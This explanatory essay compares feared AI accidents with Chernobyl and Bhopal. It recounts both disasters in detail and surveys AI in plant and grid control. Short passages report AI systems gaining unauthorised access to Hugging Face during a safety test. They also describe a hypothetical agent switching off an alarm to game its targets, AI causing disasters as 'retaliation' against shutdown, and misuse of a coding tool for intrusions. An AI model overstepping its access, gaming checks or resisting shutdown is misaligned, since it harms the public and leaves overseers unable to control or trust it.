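# AI and industrial disaster: what an accident on the scale of Chernobyl or Bhopal could look like, and how it is anticipated

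## What the comparison with Chernobyl and Bhopal means

For more than a decade, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have compared the harm it could do with two industrial accidents of the 1980s: the leak of toxic gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984, and the explosion of a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine in 1986. The comparison returned to the news on 3 November 2026, when the Guardian published an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," Hinton said. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he meant an AI-powered attack that causes a massive brownout (a drop in the voltage of a power grid) or brings the financial system to a stop.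 Hinton thought the world could recover from such an attack, and that it would make world leaders "sit up and take notice".

Press accounts of the interview disagree on whether the brownout would cause the financial disruption. Landymore writes that the brownout itself can take down the world's financial system. EconoTimes' *Hinton Warns AI Could Brown Out Power Grids and Disrupt Finance* (2026) describes two separate events, an attack on a grid and an incident that puts the financial system out of action for a week. Szily's Hungarian report, *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), also separates the two events, but describes the power cut as worldwide. The version with separate events is probably the right one, and it is also the less demanding forecast, since neither event has to cause the other.

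Hinton thinks the warning shot has already come. He compared the summer's incidents with AI agents to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. *AI-godfather slår alarm* (Madsen, 2026) identifies the incident as a safety test in which OpenAI's AI systems gained unauthorised access, on their own, to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

### Other versions of the warning

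Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, attributes a different comparison with Chernobyl to the head of a leading AI company, whom he does not name. In the version reported in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025), the executive believes the industry is in an arms race that only governments can stop, does not expect them to act without "a Chernobyl-scale disaster", and therefore considers such a disaster "the best we can hope for". Russell repeated the remark at a summit in Delhi, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, and again in a podcast.

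The executive calls a Chernobyl-scale disaster the "best case" only in comparison with the much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe the executive expects later if governments do not step in. Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, quotes the fullest account, from the podcast. In that account, no company stops alone because one that held back its next system until it knew how to control it would go out of business, and its investors would dismiss the chief executive first. This is hearsay from one witness about one anonymous speaker, though Russell has told it consistently.

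In February 2026 Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, called a Hindenburg moment for AI "very plausible" in an interview for The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026). The Hindenburg, a 245-metre airship full of hydrogen, caught fire while preparing to land in New Jersey in 1937, and 36 people died. Sample (2026), in *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'*, reports Wooldridge's argument that companies are so desperate for customers that they release products before anyone fully understands what the products can do or where they fail. His examples, in RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026), are a lethal software update for self-driving vehicles and an AI-driven breach of airline systems. Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026) records him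 calling current systems "quite marvellously weird", capable of things most people cannot do and liable to fail in ways nobody predicts. Such unpredictability would make a hasty release dangerous because testers cannot simply check a short list of likely faults.

James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, made the oldest of these comparisons and the only one to name Bhopal. He wrote *What Do Bhopal And Chernobyl Have To Do With Artificial Intelligence?* in the mid-2010s, shortly after Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had said publicly that they feared AI. He argues that "innovation races far ahead of stewardship". Union Carbide, the American chemical company behind the Bhopal plant, learned not to make pesticides in densely populated areas only after thousands of people died. Barrat argues that AI is worse than earlier technologies because people can clean up after a fire or a bomb, whereas computer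 code "instantly goes global" and nobody can find every copy.

Accidents with older technology can also spread. Fallout from Chernobyl crossed Ukraine, Belarus and Russia, and smaller amounts reached much of the rest of Europe, as Physics World's *Chernobyl at 40* notes. An AI error that opens the wrong valve does its damage around that valve, though the fault can spread if many plants run the same software. Barrat's essay is mostly about machines that improve themselves beyond human control. It takes from the two disasters only the lesson that people learn late, and does not draw on how the gas escaped or the reactor exploded.

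### A size, an attack and a shock

These statements use "Chernobyl" to mean different things. Sometimes it means an accident of a certain size. Hinton uses it for an attack. Russell's executive uses it chiefly for a shock that pushes governments to act, an effect Hinton also wants. Wooldridge uses it for a shock to public confidence, and he fears that people would lose interest in AI altogether.

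An event can resemble Chernobyl or Bhopal in the harm it does, its effect on public trust or its accidental cause without resembling them in the other two. The Hindenburg killed 36 people, far fewer than Bhopal, but it is still the standard image of a technology losing the public's trust. An attack can do enormous harm without being an accident. Russell's list of Chernobyl-scale events, in the interview with Whitworth, contains no industrial accident: he names a coordinated trading attack that causes a global recession, cyberattacks that bring down global communications, a war or civil conflict that starts because AI has influenced people's opinions, and a small engineered pandemic. Of the examples these men give of what AI might do, only the faulty update for self-driving vehicles is something most people would call an accident. Chernobyl itself was not an attack; Physics World describes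 a badly designed reactor that ran out of control during a safety test.

An industrial accident is an unintended release of energy or toxic material from a technical system, or an unintended loss of an essential service, that harms people or property. A grid failure counts unless someone caused it deliberately.

### A waterworks as an example

An ordinary waterworks might disinfect a town's water with chlorine stored as a liquid under pressure. The chlorine is a hazard, meaning a source of possible harm, whether or not anything has gone wrong. If a container leaks, the liquid turns into a poisonous gas. Dosing is also a hazard, because too much chlorine makes the water harmful and too little leaves germs in it.

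A barrier is anything that stops a hazard from causing harm. The works has several: a gas detector that closes a valve, a limit on the dosing pump's speed, and an operator who knows what readings to expect for the season and weather.

Operational technology is the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. In a water plant, it includes the chlorine sensor in the outgoing pipe, the controller that runs the pump and the screen the operator watches. The computer that prints the water bills is office technology, and a fault in it would not poison anyone unless it was connected to the pump. Plant equipment tends to stay in service for a very long time, and AI could too. *AI Accidents*, a report from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, warned that governments, businesses and militaries were preparing to put "flawed, fragile" AI into critical systems, and that machine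 learning models from 2020 could still be running decades later.

In closed-loop control, a computer changes the plant's settings without a person approving each change. If the software only recommends a dose and the operator enters it, the loop is open, and the operator is a barrier against a wrong dose. Simple closed loops are much older than modern AI. A controller that adjusts a pump's speed to the chlorine level needs a few lines of arithmetic, and an engineer can work out in advance how it will respond to any reading, which nobody can do for a large trained model.

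An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. The manager of the works might tell an agent to cut the chemical bill by a tenth without breaching the legal limits. The agent could then read a year of logs, write a program to analyse them, sign in to the control system and change the dosing schedule. A person could check each step, but the saving from using an agent comes largely from not having anyone do so.

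### Accident, misuse and misalignment

Suppose a town's water comes out badly over-chlorinated. Perhaps the dosing software was trained on data from several dry years, and then a flood sent muddy water through the intake that was unlike anything in that data. This would be an accident in the ordinary sense, because the software had the right objective but set the wrong dose.

Alternatively, an intruder could have used AI to break into the control system and turn the pump up. This would be misuse, because a person intended harm and used AI as the tool. Misuse already happens, though not yet with this result. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Anthropic's coding tool to try to break into around 30 organisations. Fortune lists chemical manufacturers among the targets.

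The remaining possibility is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues an aim its makers did not intend. If the agent's instructions reward low chemical costs and a clean alarm record, it could improve the record by switching off an alarm instead of dosing correctly, even though nobody asked it to. In remarks quoted by Fortune, Hinton also distinguishes misalignment from misuse, calling bad actors misusing AI "very different from the risk of AI itself becoming a bad actor". As he told Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, his larger fear is a superintelligent system that treats people simply as an obstacle.

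Most cases can be classified as misuse if a person intended the harm and as an industrial accident if no person did. An accident points to plain error if the system was working towards the aim its makers gave it, and to misalignment if it was not. Both are industrial accidents because the definition counts only human intention.

The distinction matters when engineers calculate how often several barriers will fail together. They usually assume that barriers fail by chance, as they do with an ordinary fault such as muddy water. But an intruder may well disable the gas detector on purpose, and a misaligned agent may do so because the detector stands between it and its target. The calculation is too low when an intruder or agent is working around the barriers in this way.

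Real cases can fit more than one category, as the Hugging Face incident shows. From OpenAI's side it was an accident, because a safety test escaped its bounds, while Hugging Face suffered a break-in. Gardels writes that the model "went rogue by its own reasoning", which describes misalignment. Which word fits best depends on what the testers had asked for and how far the systems went beyond it.

Other cases are also hard to classify. If a criminal locks the waterworks' computers for ransom and the dosing pump then sticks at full speed, the criminal has poisoned the water by accident through a deliberate attack. Haste can contribute to more than one category. Wooldridge cites chatbots whose safeguards are easy to bypass as a sign that companies put sales before testing, and such careless releases make misuse easier. The damage alone would not show whether people or AI systems had started one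 of Russell's four scenarios. He says people could start any of them using AI as a tool, or AI systems could do so as a "retaliatory warning" against being shut down.

Hinton's forecast leaves unclear whether the disaster would be an attack or an accident. EconoTimes describes an "AI-enabled" attack, and TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off* describes AI that someone could use to shut down financial systems. Both suggest a human culprit. Landymore writes that the AI systems could act either on their own or under someone's direction. If an AI agent caused a brownout that no person wanted, Hinton's Chernobyl would be an industrial accident.

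### How large is "Chernobyl-scale"?

The speakers give few numbers. Hinton gives a duration of one week. Russell is more definite, and estimates that each of his scenarios would cause thousands to millions of deaths, directly or through economic collapse, and cost several hundred billion to trillions of dollars. He also explains that size matters for policy because the tolerable probability of an event depends on how bad it is. If one chance in ten million per year is acceptable for a nuclear meltdown, he told Whitworth, the acceptable chance of human extinction has to be ten to a hundred times lower.

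Five quantities are enough to compare accidents. Keeping them separate is better than adding them into one score, because adding them means putting a price on a life.

| Quantity | What to count | Level comparable with Chernobyl or Bhopal |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Immediate deaths, with estimates of later and indirect ones given separately | 1,000 or more |
| Injuries | People who need medical treatment | 10,000 or more |
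| Displacement | People who have to leave their homes for a month or longer | 100,000 or more |
| Cost | Damage, clean-up, compensation and lost output | $100 billion or more |
| Duration | Time until people can use the land or the service again | A year for land, a week for an essential service |

The thresholds are round numbers, and changing one by a factor of two would make little difference. An event belongs in the class if it reaches any of the first four. Requiring all four would exclude both Bhopal and Chernobyl. Bhopal qualifies on deaths and injuries, and Chernobyl qualifies on displacement and cost. Whether Chernobyl also qualifies on deaths depends on how one estimates later cancers. Duration alone should not be enough, because a service can be down for a week without much harm to anyone.

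The Hindenburg disaster falls far short of every threshold. A lethal update to self-driving vehicles would have to kill about thirty times as many people as the Hindenburg did to reach the first threshold, which is conceivable only if a large fleet received the update before anyone noticed the fault. Hinton's week without a financial system might kill few people directly, but it would probably meet the cost threshold. The world economy produces more than $2 trillion a week, so losing a twentieth of one week's output would be enough.

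## How the Chernobyl and Bhopal accidents happened

Both accidents happened outside ordinary production. The crew at Chernobyl was running a safety test before a planned shutdown. The factory at Bhopal had stopped making methyl isocyanate, the chemical that escaped, six weeks before the accident, and its owners planned to close the site by the end of the month.

### The Chernobyl reactor

INSAG, a panel of safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reported on Chernobyl in 1986 and again in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7. The second report reprints the findings of a Soviet commission led by N. A. Shteynberg, including a second-by-second chronology of the last minutes before the accident.

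The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which water flows up through tubes that hold the uranium fuel and boils on the way. Graphite around the tubes slows the neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going. The water carries heat away and also absorbs some neutrons. When more of it turns to steam, it absorbs fewer, and the reaction speeds up.

Engineers call the steam bubbles voids. Reactivity is the tendency of the chain reaction to grow, and the void coefficient is how much reactivity changes for each extra per cent of void in the coolant. If the coefficient is positive, a rise in power makes more steam, which raises the power further.

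In an RBMK, the void coefficient, which measures how steam in the cooling water affects reactivity, was negative with fresh fuel. It rose as the fuel burned and as operators pulled out control rods, which absorb neutrons. With well-burned fuel, losing all the water would have added reactivity equal to four to five times the "delayed neutron fraction", the small share of neutrons, under 1%, that appear some seconds after an atom splits. Operators can control a reactor only because the chain reaction depends on these delayed neutrons. Once the added reactivity exceeds that fraction, the reaction can grow without them, and power can multiply in a fraction of a second. In normal running, other effects outweighed that of the steam and the reactor resisted a rise in power, but on the night of the accident they did not.

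The control rods also had a flaw. Most had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, which kept water out of the channel when the rod was up. When the rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, it first replaced that water with graphite, which absorbs far fewer neutrons. This could increase power at the bottom of the core for the first few seconds of the 18 that full insertion took.

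### The test and the delay

If the Chernobyl station lost its outside electricity supply, the pumps that cooled the core would still need power. The designers wanted to supply it from the turbine, which keeps spinning for a while after its steam stops, until diesel generators took over. Unit 4 went into service in December 1983 although nobody had shown that this worked. A trial on another unit in 1982 had failed because the generator could not keep up its current for long enough. The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986* records that the power again ran down too quickly in 1985, and that the 1986 test was meant to try new voltage regulators.

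The crew began lowering the power at 01:06 on 25 April. At 14:00, with the reactor at about half power, they disconnected the emergency core cooling system, as the test programme required. The controller of the Kiev grid asked them at the same hour to postpone the test. The emergency cooling stayed off throughout, and the crew did not resume lowering the power until 23:10, so the night shift ran the test.

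At 00:28 on 26 April, while the crew was switching between two automatic control systems, the reactor's thermal power fell from about 500 megawatts to 30, roughly 1% of its normal output. The Shteynberg commission could not establish why. The test required 700 megawatts, and raising the power again was difficult because xenon-135, a fission by-product that absorbs neutrons, builds up for some hours after a reactor's power drops. The operators pulled out more control rods to compensate. By 01:03 they had reached 200 megawatts and decided to run the test at that level.

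The rules required the operators to keep a margin equivalent to at least 15 control rods in the core. At 01:22:30 the margin was eight rods, but nobody in the control room knew. Engineers at another power station calculated it after the accident from data on a magnetic tape. Chernobyl's computer was about 50 metres from the control desk and needed 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the margin. The operators thought they needed the margin to even out the power across a very large core. They did not know that a low margin also raised the void coefficient, or that it left the rods in a position where inserting them would first add power.

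The operators had also switched on two extra pumps, so all eight were running. The water entering the core was only about 3°C below boiling, so a small rise in power would turn a lot of it to steam in the lower part of the core. INSAG-7 attributes the water being so close to boiling partly to the high flow. A critic in Nuclear Engineering International rejected that explanation as an old error, and the Shteynberg commission thought the low power mattered more.

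### Why the shutdown button added power

At 01:23:04 the operators shut off the steam to the turbine, and the four pumps it was driving began to slow. For more than half a minute, no instrument showed anything that required action. According to the Soviet account of 1986, the power surge began as the pumps slowed, because the reduced flow let more water boil. Soviet and American researchers later calculated that this effect was negligible.

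At 01:23:40 the senior reactor control engineer pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the commission never established. The control rods all started down from the top together. Power fell in the upper part of the core, where the absorbers were entering, and rose in the lower part, where graphite was displacing water. The two halves were behaving almost as separate reactors because the xenon was most concentrated between them.

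Three seconds later, the alarms for rising power came on, and the reactor was above 530 megawatts. Fuel in the lower core broke up and came into contact with the water, which flashed to steam. The void effect spread the surge through the rest of the core. In one set of calculations, power reached either 31 or 64 times its starting level after six and a half seconds, depending on a 20% difference in the assumed starting conditions.

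The space around the core could vent the steam from only two burst tubes. According to the commission, bursting three or four was enough to destroy the reactor. The pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover plate, which tore the remaining tubes and jammed the control rods about halfway down. According to the European Nuclear Society, a second explosion threw out burning fuel and graphite and let in air, and the graphite in the core caught fire.

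This sequence is disputed. The commission says that pressing the button started the accident, while the IAEA's advisers say only that the rods were "probably" decisive. The institute that had designed the reactor also calculated that power shifted towards the bottom, but it found the shift too small to break the fuel, so it looked for an additional cause, such as failing pumps. After four years nobody had published proof of one. The commission's version is more convincing, partly because it needs no further event and partly because the institute had an obvious interest in another answer.

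### How INSAG-7 moved the blame

In Vienna in August 1986, the Soviet delegation blamed the Chernobyl accident on "an extremely improbable combination of violations of instructions and operating rules" by the staff. It did not mention the flaw in the reactor's control rods. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) largely accepted the Soviet explanation in its first report.

The IAEA's advisers withdrew several of the charges against the Chernobyl crew in 1992. No rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts, though one should have. The chief engineer had authorised disconnecting the emergency cooling, which made no difference to the accident. The crew had also blocked a signal that would have shut the reactor down when the turbine stopped. According to the first report, this signal would have saved the reactor. But the procedures required the crew to block it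 at low power. The signal would also have dropped the same rods from the same position as the later emergency shutdown, so it might only have destroyed the reactor half a minute sooner.

Engineers had discovered the rods' effect in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other RBMK stations and promised changes but did not make them. An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 had pointed to related weaknesses, but the staff at Chernobyl never learned its real causes.

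The advisers still held the operators partly responsible. The crew had also let the rod margin fall below the limit on the morning of 25 April, and had kept the reactor running although the rules required a shutdown. When they could not reach 700 megawatts that night, they changed the test on the spot instead of stopping it, which the advisers considered the worst thing they did. But the advisers seem right to have shifted blame towards the design, because operators cannot be expected to guess that the button for stopping a reactor may first increase its power.

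### The tank at Bhopal

Union Carbide India Limited made Sevin, an insecticide, at Bhopal. To make it, the plant produced methyl isocyanate (MIC), an intermediate that was used up in the next step. MIC is highly toxic, boils at 39°C, and has a vapour heavier than air. It also reacts violently with water.

On the night of the Bhopal accident, one underground tank, E610, held about 42 tonnes of methyl isocyanate (MIC). The factory could use up to three tonnes a day, according to Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Remembering Bhopal 40 years on* (2024), so this was at least two weeks' supply. Operators were supposed to keep the tank no more than half full, but it was well over that limit. Running the reactions in a different order would have produced the same insecticide without MIC, but at a higher cost, according to the French Ministry for Sustainable Development's *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide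 plant* (2014).

The Bhopal factory was losing about $4 million a year, and a cost-cutting programme in 1983 reduced staff, maintenance and inspections. In October 1984 the operators made a last batch of methyl isocyanate (MIC) and ran the distillation too hot, which left 12–16% chloroform in the product instead of the permitted 0.5%. They meant to turn the stock into insecticide and then close, but the unrest after Indira Gandhi's assassination on 31 October held up the work for most of November. When they tried to empty tank E610 on 30 November and 1 December, it could not hold the nitrogen pressure needed to push the liquid out.

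On the evening of 2 December, a worker began washing out pipes connected to the vent system of tank E610. Nobody had inserted the metal plate that should have sealed off the section he was washing. At some point, by this route or another, between 450 and 1,000 kilograms of water entered the tank.

Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), a summary of the company's first investigation, gives the pressure in the tank as 1.1 bar at 22:20 and 1.7 bar at 23:00. The shift changed between these readings. The second was within the normal range, so the new operator had no reason to worry unless he knew the first. At about 23:30 workers noticed their eyes stinging and went to look for a leak. Ayres and Rohatgi (1987), in *Bhopal*, report that the supervisor heard of a drip at 23:45 and decided to deal with it after the tea break. Small leaks were common. Some time between 00:15 and 00:45, depending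 on the account, the pressure rose rapidly past the top of the gauge, the concrete over the tank cracked and the safety valve opened. The valve stayed open for about two hours.

The reaction between the water and the MIC supplied only part of the heat. Ayres and Rohatgi calculate that boiling off 50 tonnes of MIC by that reaction alone would have taken 1.5 tonnes of water. As the tank warmed, the MIC also began to react with itself, its molecules joining in threes and giving off more heat. The excess chloroform broke down and released chloride, which corroded steel, and the dissolved iron sped up this second reaction. The contents eventually passed 200°C.

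Estimates of how much gas escaped at Bhopal range from 28 tonnes to more than 40. The lower end is more likely, because investigators found about 12.5 tonnes of residue still in the tank.

### The barriers at Bhopal

In June the company had shut down the refrigeration that should have kept the MIC near 0°C, and the tank was at 15–20°C. This may have been the most damaging cost cut of all, since MIC reacts with itself up to 200 times faster at 25°C than at 0°C. Staff had also disconnected the tank's temperature alarm, because the tank was now always warm enough to set it off.

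A third tank was available to take the overflow. It held less than a tonne, but its faulty gauge showed that it was a fifth full, and nobody opened the valve.

The scrubber, a tower in which caustic soda neutralises escaping gas, had been on standby since 23 October. The operators tried to start it but could not tell from the control room whether it had started. Even at full capacity, it was too small for the leak. Gas was escaping at roughly 15 tonnes an hour, while Ayres and Rohatgi put the scrubber's capacity at about eight tonnes an hour in one passage and 86 kilograms an hour in another.

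The flare was the next safeguard and should have burned any gas that got past the scrubber, but workers had removed a corroded section of its pipe and not yet replaced it. Macleod (2014), in *Impressions of Bhopal*, thinks a working flare could have greatly reduced the harm, while Ayres and Rohatgi think that lighting it in such a large release would have caused an explosion. Firewater jets set up as a curtain reached only 12–15 metres, too low to reach the gas escaping at 33 metres.

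At Bhopal, an operator sounded the toxic gas siren at about 00:50. Five minutes later, staff turned off the part the town could hear, following a procedure meant to avoid alarming people over small leaks, and did not turn it on again until 02:30. The plant manager learned of the leak from the city magistrate. Nobody had told the neighbours that a wet cloth over the nose and mouth would help, or that they should run across the wind rather than with it.

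Several of these barriers would have been inadequate even in good repair. Only the refrigeration and a smaller stock would have taken effect before a large cloud formed, and neither required anyone to react quickly.

### The sabotage dispute

In March 1985 Union Carbide's investigators said that someone could have let water into the tank "inadvertently or deliberately", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Water in Tank Blamed for Bhopal Toxic Gas Disaster*. The company later took the firmer position that it was deliberate. Its consultants, Arthur D. Little, concluded that a disgruntled worker had removed a pressure gauge from the tank and attached a water hose in its place. On this theory he wanted to spoil a batch of chemicals, so the deaths would still have been unintended.

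The best argument for the theory concerns water pressure. The Indian government's scientists held that the water came from the pipe-washing, so it would have had to climb into a raised pipe and travel more than a hundred metres. According to the consultants' figures in History Today's *Clearing the Fog*, the hose could push water up only 21 centimetres with three drains open, and the water needed to climb 3.1 metres. Investigators who drilled into the pipe two months later found it dry. The consultants also cited a missing gauge, a sketch that may show a hose on a tank, and altered log sheets.

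Most of these points can be answered. For part of the time only two drains were flowing, so the water may have climbed higher than the calculation allows. Hot gas rushing out of the tank could have dried the pipe. The tank's failure to hold nitrogen suggests that a valve was already leaking. In 1982 Union Carbide's own auditors had warned that staff at Bhopal cleaned filters without sealing off the lines, and that valves often leaked. The workers on shift deny the sabotage story. Union Carbide was paying the consultants, and CrimeTalk's *Flowers at the altar of profit and power* notes that Ashok Kalelkar, who presented the sabotage theory at a conference in 1988, had served on the company's investigating team.

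Even if the pressure argument is sound, it counts only against the pipe-washing theory, and the water could still have entered by accident. A worker trying to force nitrogen into a tank that would not take it could have connected the water hose by mistake. The lines had different colours and nozzles, but Macleod notes that British drivers put the wrong fuel in their cars about 150,000 times a year. She also describes a fourth theory, in which water seeped in over several weeks.

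Nobody is likely to settle now whether the water got in by mistake or through sabotage, because the Indian government kept the company's investigators away from witnesses for about a year and each side had billions of rupees at stake. A mistake remains more probable, since the evidence for sabotage is circumstantial. Sabotage would also explain only how the water got in, not why the refrigeration was turned off in June or why the tank was filled past its limit.

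### Counting the victims

The official count of immediate deaths at Bhopal is 2,259, and the state government's total is 3,787. The Indian government later gave the country's Supreme Court a figure of 15,248. Other estimates collected by the French Ministry for Sustainable Development range from 5,000 to 25,000. Injury estimates range from 200,000 to 800,000, and the official figure is about 555,000.

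Death tolls for Bhopal differ partly because some stop after the first days and others include people who died of lung disease years later. The authorities also counted deaths to pay compensation, and families without papers or money for a lawyer found it hard to prove a claim. Researchers lost track of most of the exposed people they were following. Nobody knows exactly what was in the gas, which makes it harder to tell its late effects from illnesses common in a poor district. The injury figures count sore eyes as well as ruined lungs, and the official total includes only about 3,900 people with severe, permanent disabilities.

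There is no reliable count of the people who fled Bhopal. Many left that night, and many left again two weeks later, when the authorities restarted the plant to use up the remaining MIC.

At Chernobyl, two workers died in the explosion and 29 more people died within about three months, 28 of them from radiation sickness. Doctors confirmed radiation sickness in 134 people altogether. Among children who drank contaminated milk, more than 5,000 cases of thyroid cancer had appeared by 2005, few of them fatal. Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people in 1986, and later resettlement brought the total to between 330,000 and 350,000.

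Researchers have to calculate Chernobyl's long-term death toll because they cannot distinguish the cancers it caused from those that would have occurred anyway. They multiply estimated radiation doses by a risk per unit of dose. A 2005 IAEA publication gave an estimate of up to 4,000 eventual deaths, mainly among the most heavily exposed groups. Estimates that include the very small doses received across the rest of Europe are several times higher, and they depend on the assumption that harm is proportional to dose even at those levels.

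### What the two accidents share

Both organisations had received warnings. In September 1984 a safety survey at Union Carbide's sister plant in West Virginia described how water might start a runaway reaction in a methyl isocyanate tank, according to the Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Rethinking Bhopal*. The company does not seem to have passed the warning on to Bhopal.

The accidents differ most in how the barriers failed. At Bhopal they were switched off, dismantled or too small, while at Chernobyl the crew used the most important barrier and it made the accident worse. The first five features in the table are worth looking for wherever an AI error might lead to a disaster of this size.

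| Feature | Chernobyl | Bhopal |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated hazard | A core whose power could grow tens of times over in seconds | About 42 tonnes of MIC in one tank |
| Barriers already out of service | Emergency cooling off (with no effect on the outcome); shutdown rods too far out to work | Refrigeration, temperature alarm and flare out of action; scrubber on standby |
| Knowledge that did not reach operators | The rod flaw, found in 1983; the causes of the 1975 Leningrad accident | The 1984 warning of a runaway reaction |
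| Cost or schedule pressure | Mainly schedule: a test nine hours late, tied to a planned shutdown | Mainly cost: a loss-making plant about to close |
| People living nearby | Pripyat, a town of nearly 50,000 about 3 km away | Shanty towns right beside the site |
| Time from first clear sign to disaster | Seconds | An hour or more |
| Main harm | Displacement and contaminated land | Deaths and injuries, many within hours |

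## AI in control of a plant, a grid or a water supply

An AI error can injure people at a plant only if it affects a valve, a pump or a switch. How easily that can happen depends on where the AI is in the control system and on who or what can stop its output.

### The control chain

In some chemical plants, two liquids react in a steel tank and give off heat, and cold water running through a jacket around the tank cools it. A sensor measures the temperature in the tank and sends the reading to a controller, a small industrial computer, which compares it with the setting chosen by the staff. If the reading is 72°C and the setting is 70°C, the controller works out how much further to open the cooling valve and sends the valve a signal. More cold water flows and the tank cools. The cycle repeats every second or so.

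A power grid has the same links. Its sensors measure voltage, current and frequency. The chain ends at the fuel valves of generators and at circuit breakers, the switches that disconnect a line.

Most controllers use a formula called PID (proportional-integral-derivative). It sets the valve according to the size of the error, how long the error has lasted and how fast it is changing. Some plants add advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model of the plant to adjust several settings together. Operators monitor these controls, and can override them, through a distributed control system, a network of controllers, screens and alarms.

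The shutdown system, which engineers call a safety instrumented system, is separate from the ordinary controller and is used only to bring the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. On the tank, it might have its own thermometer and stop the feed at 82°C, whatever the controller is doing.

AI can be used in this chain as an adviser, as a closed-loop controller, or as an agent with enough access to the control software to rewrite the controller's formula or the alarm limits.

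An AI system that only advises operators can cause harm only if someone accepts its mistaken advice. A closed-loop controller can cause harm only through the valves it controls, and engineers can limit how far it moves them. An agent that edits the control software could remove those limits, and its changes would remain in effect after it finished its task.

According to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the American infrastructure security agency CISA and eight partner agencies, predictive models are typically used close to the equipment and language models in the business offices, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The agencies urge caution with any AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They also expect vendors to sell more devices with built-in AI that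 can modify the controls.

### Chemical and gas plants

The best-documented case of AI in direct control is a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, a flammable raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Neither PID control nor advanced process control had been able to do this.

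The control-system maker Yokogawa tried reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those whose results score well. The program learned on a simulator of the column. Then, for six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Since then it has moved the valves itself, without anyone approving each move. Fixed rules limit what it can do, and operators can switch it off. The plant also kept its old alarms and interlocks, automatic rules that block or force an action, such as closing a valve when a level is too high.

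In early 2022 the program ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover. Yokogawa (2023) reported a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control, during a year in which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C. In an article sponsored by Yokogawa, ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura says the system has now run for more than four years without a problem caused by the model.

Even taken at face value, the record is weak evidence about rare accidents. Four years without a failure rules out, at 95% confidence, only a rate above about three failures every four years, whereas plant designers worry about events that should happen less than once in thousands of years.

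In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an operator recalls taking several phone calls during the 35 days from colleagues who asked whether they could stop the AI, because it was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators now regard such moves as a source of know-how. But if they cannot explain why a move works, they will also find it hard to recognise a harmful one. The team would like to use the system next on polymerisation, the step that turns butadiene into rubber. Polymerisation gives off heat, so a control error can let the temperature rise, which speeds up the reaction and releases more heat.

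Saudi Aramco has gone further at its Fadhili gas plant. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that several learned controllers jointly run the acid gas removal unit there, directly and autonomously. Acid gas typically contains hydrogen sulphide, which can kill within minutes at high concentrations. Yokogawa again trained the controllers on a simulator, introduced them in phases and relied on the plant's existing safety functions. Cook (2025) reports savings of 10–15% in steam and in amine, the liquid that absorbs the gas, and about 5% in power.

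In June 2026 Honeywell announced a trial at a petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, in which AI agents deal with abnormal situations on the operator's behalf. The platform recommends some actions and takes others automatically, so a person approves only part of what it does. Its job is riskier than the one at Yokkaichi because it acts when the plant is already operating abnormally. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports that Honeywell expects the platform to let less experienced operators run plants like veterans and to widen each operator's responsibilities.

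Other companies use AI only to advise operators. In November 2026, the German chemical company Evonik described one such system in use at Marl and Antwerp. It suggests the most efficient way to separate 1-butene, a raw material, from similar molecules. The suggestion appears on a dashboard, and operators decide what to do. Steam use per tonne has fallen by about 6%, partly because the plant can run closer to its quality limits.

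### Grids, waterworks and nuclear plants

Grid operators, too, mostly use AI for advice. NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain* describes a forecasting tool in the control room of Britain's grid operator. The tool combines satellite images with weather data to forecast solar power up to 36 hours ahead, and updates the forecast every minute. Staff use it to decide how much reserve to hold in case supply falls short. Its developer, the non-profit Open Climate Fix, says the tool has halved forecasting errors and saves £30 million a year, according to pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025). The savings come from buying less reserve, so less is available if a forecast is badly wrong.

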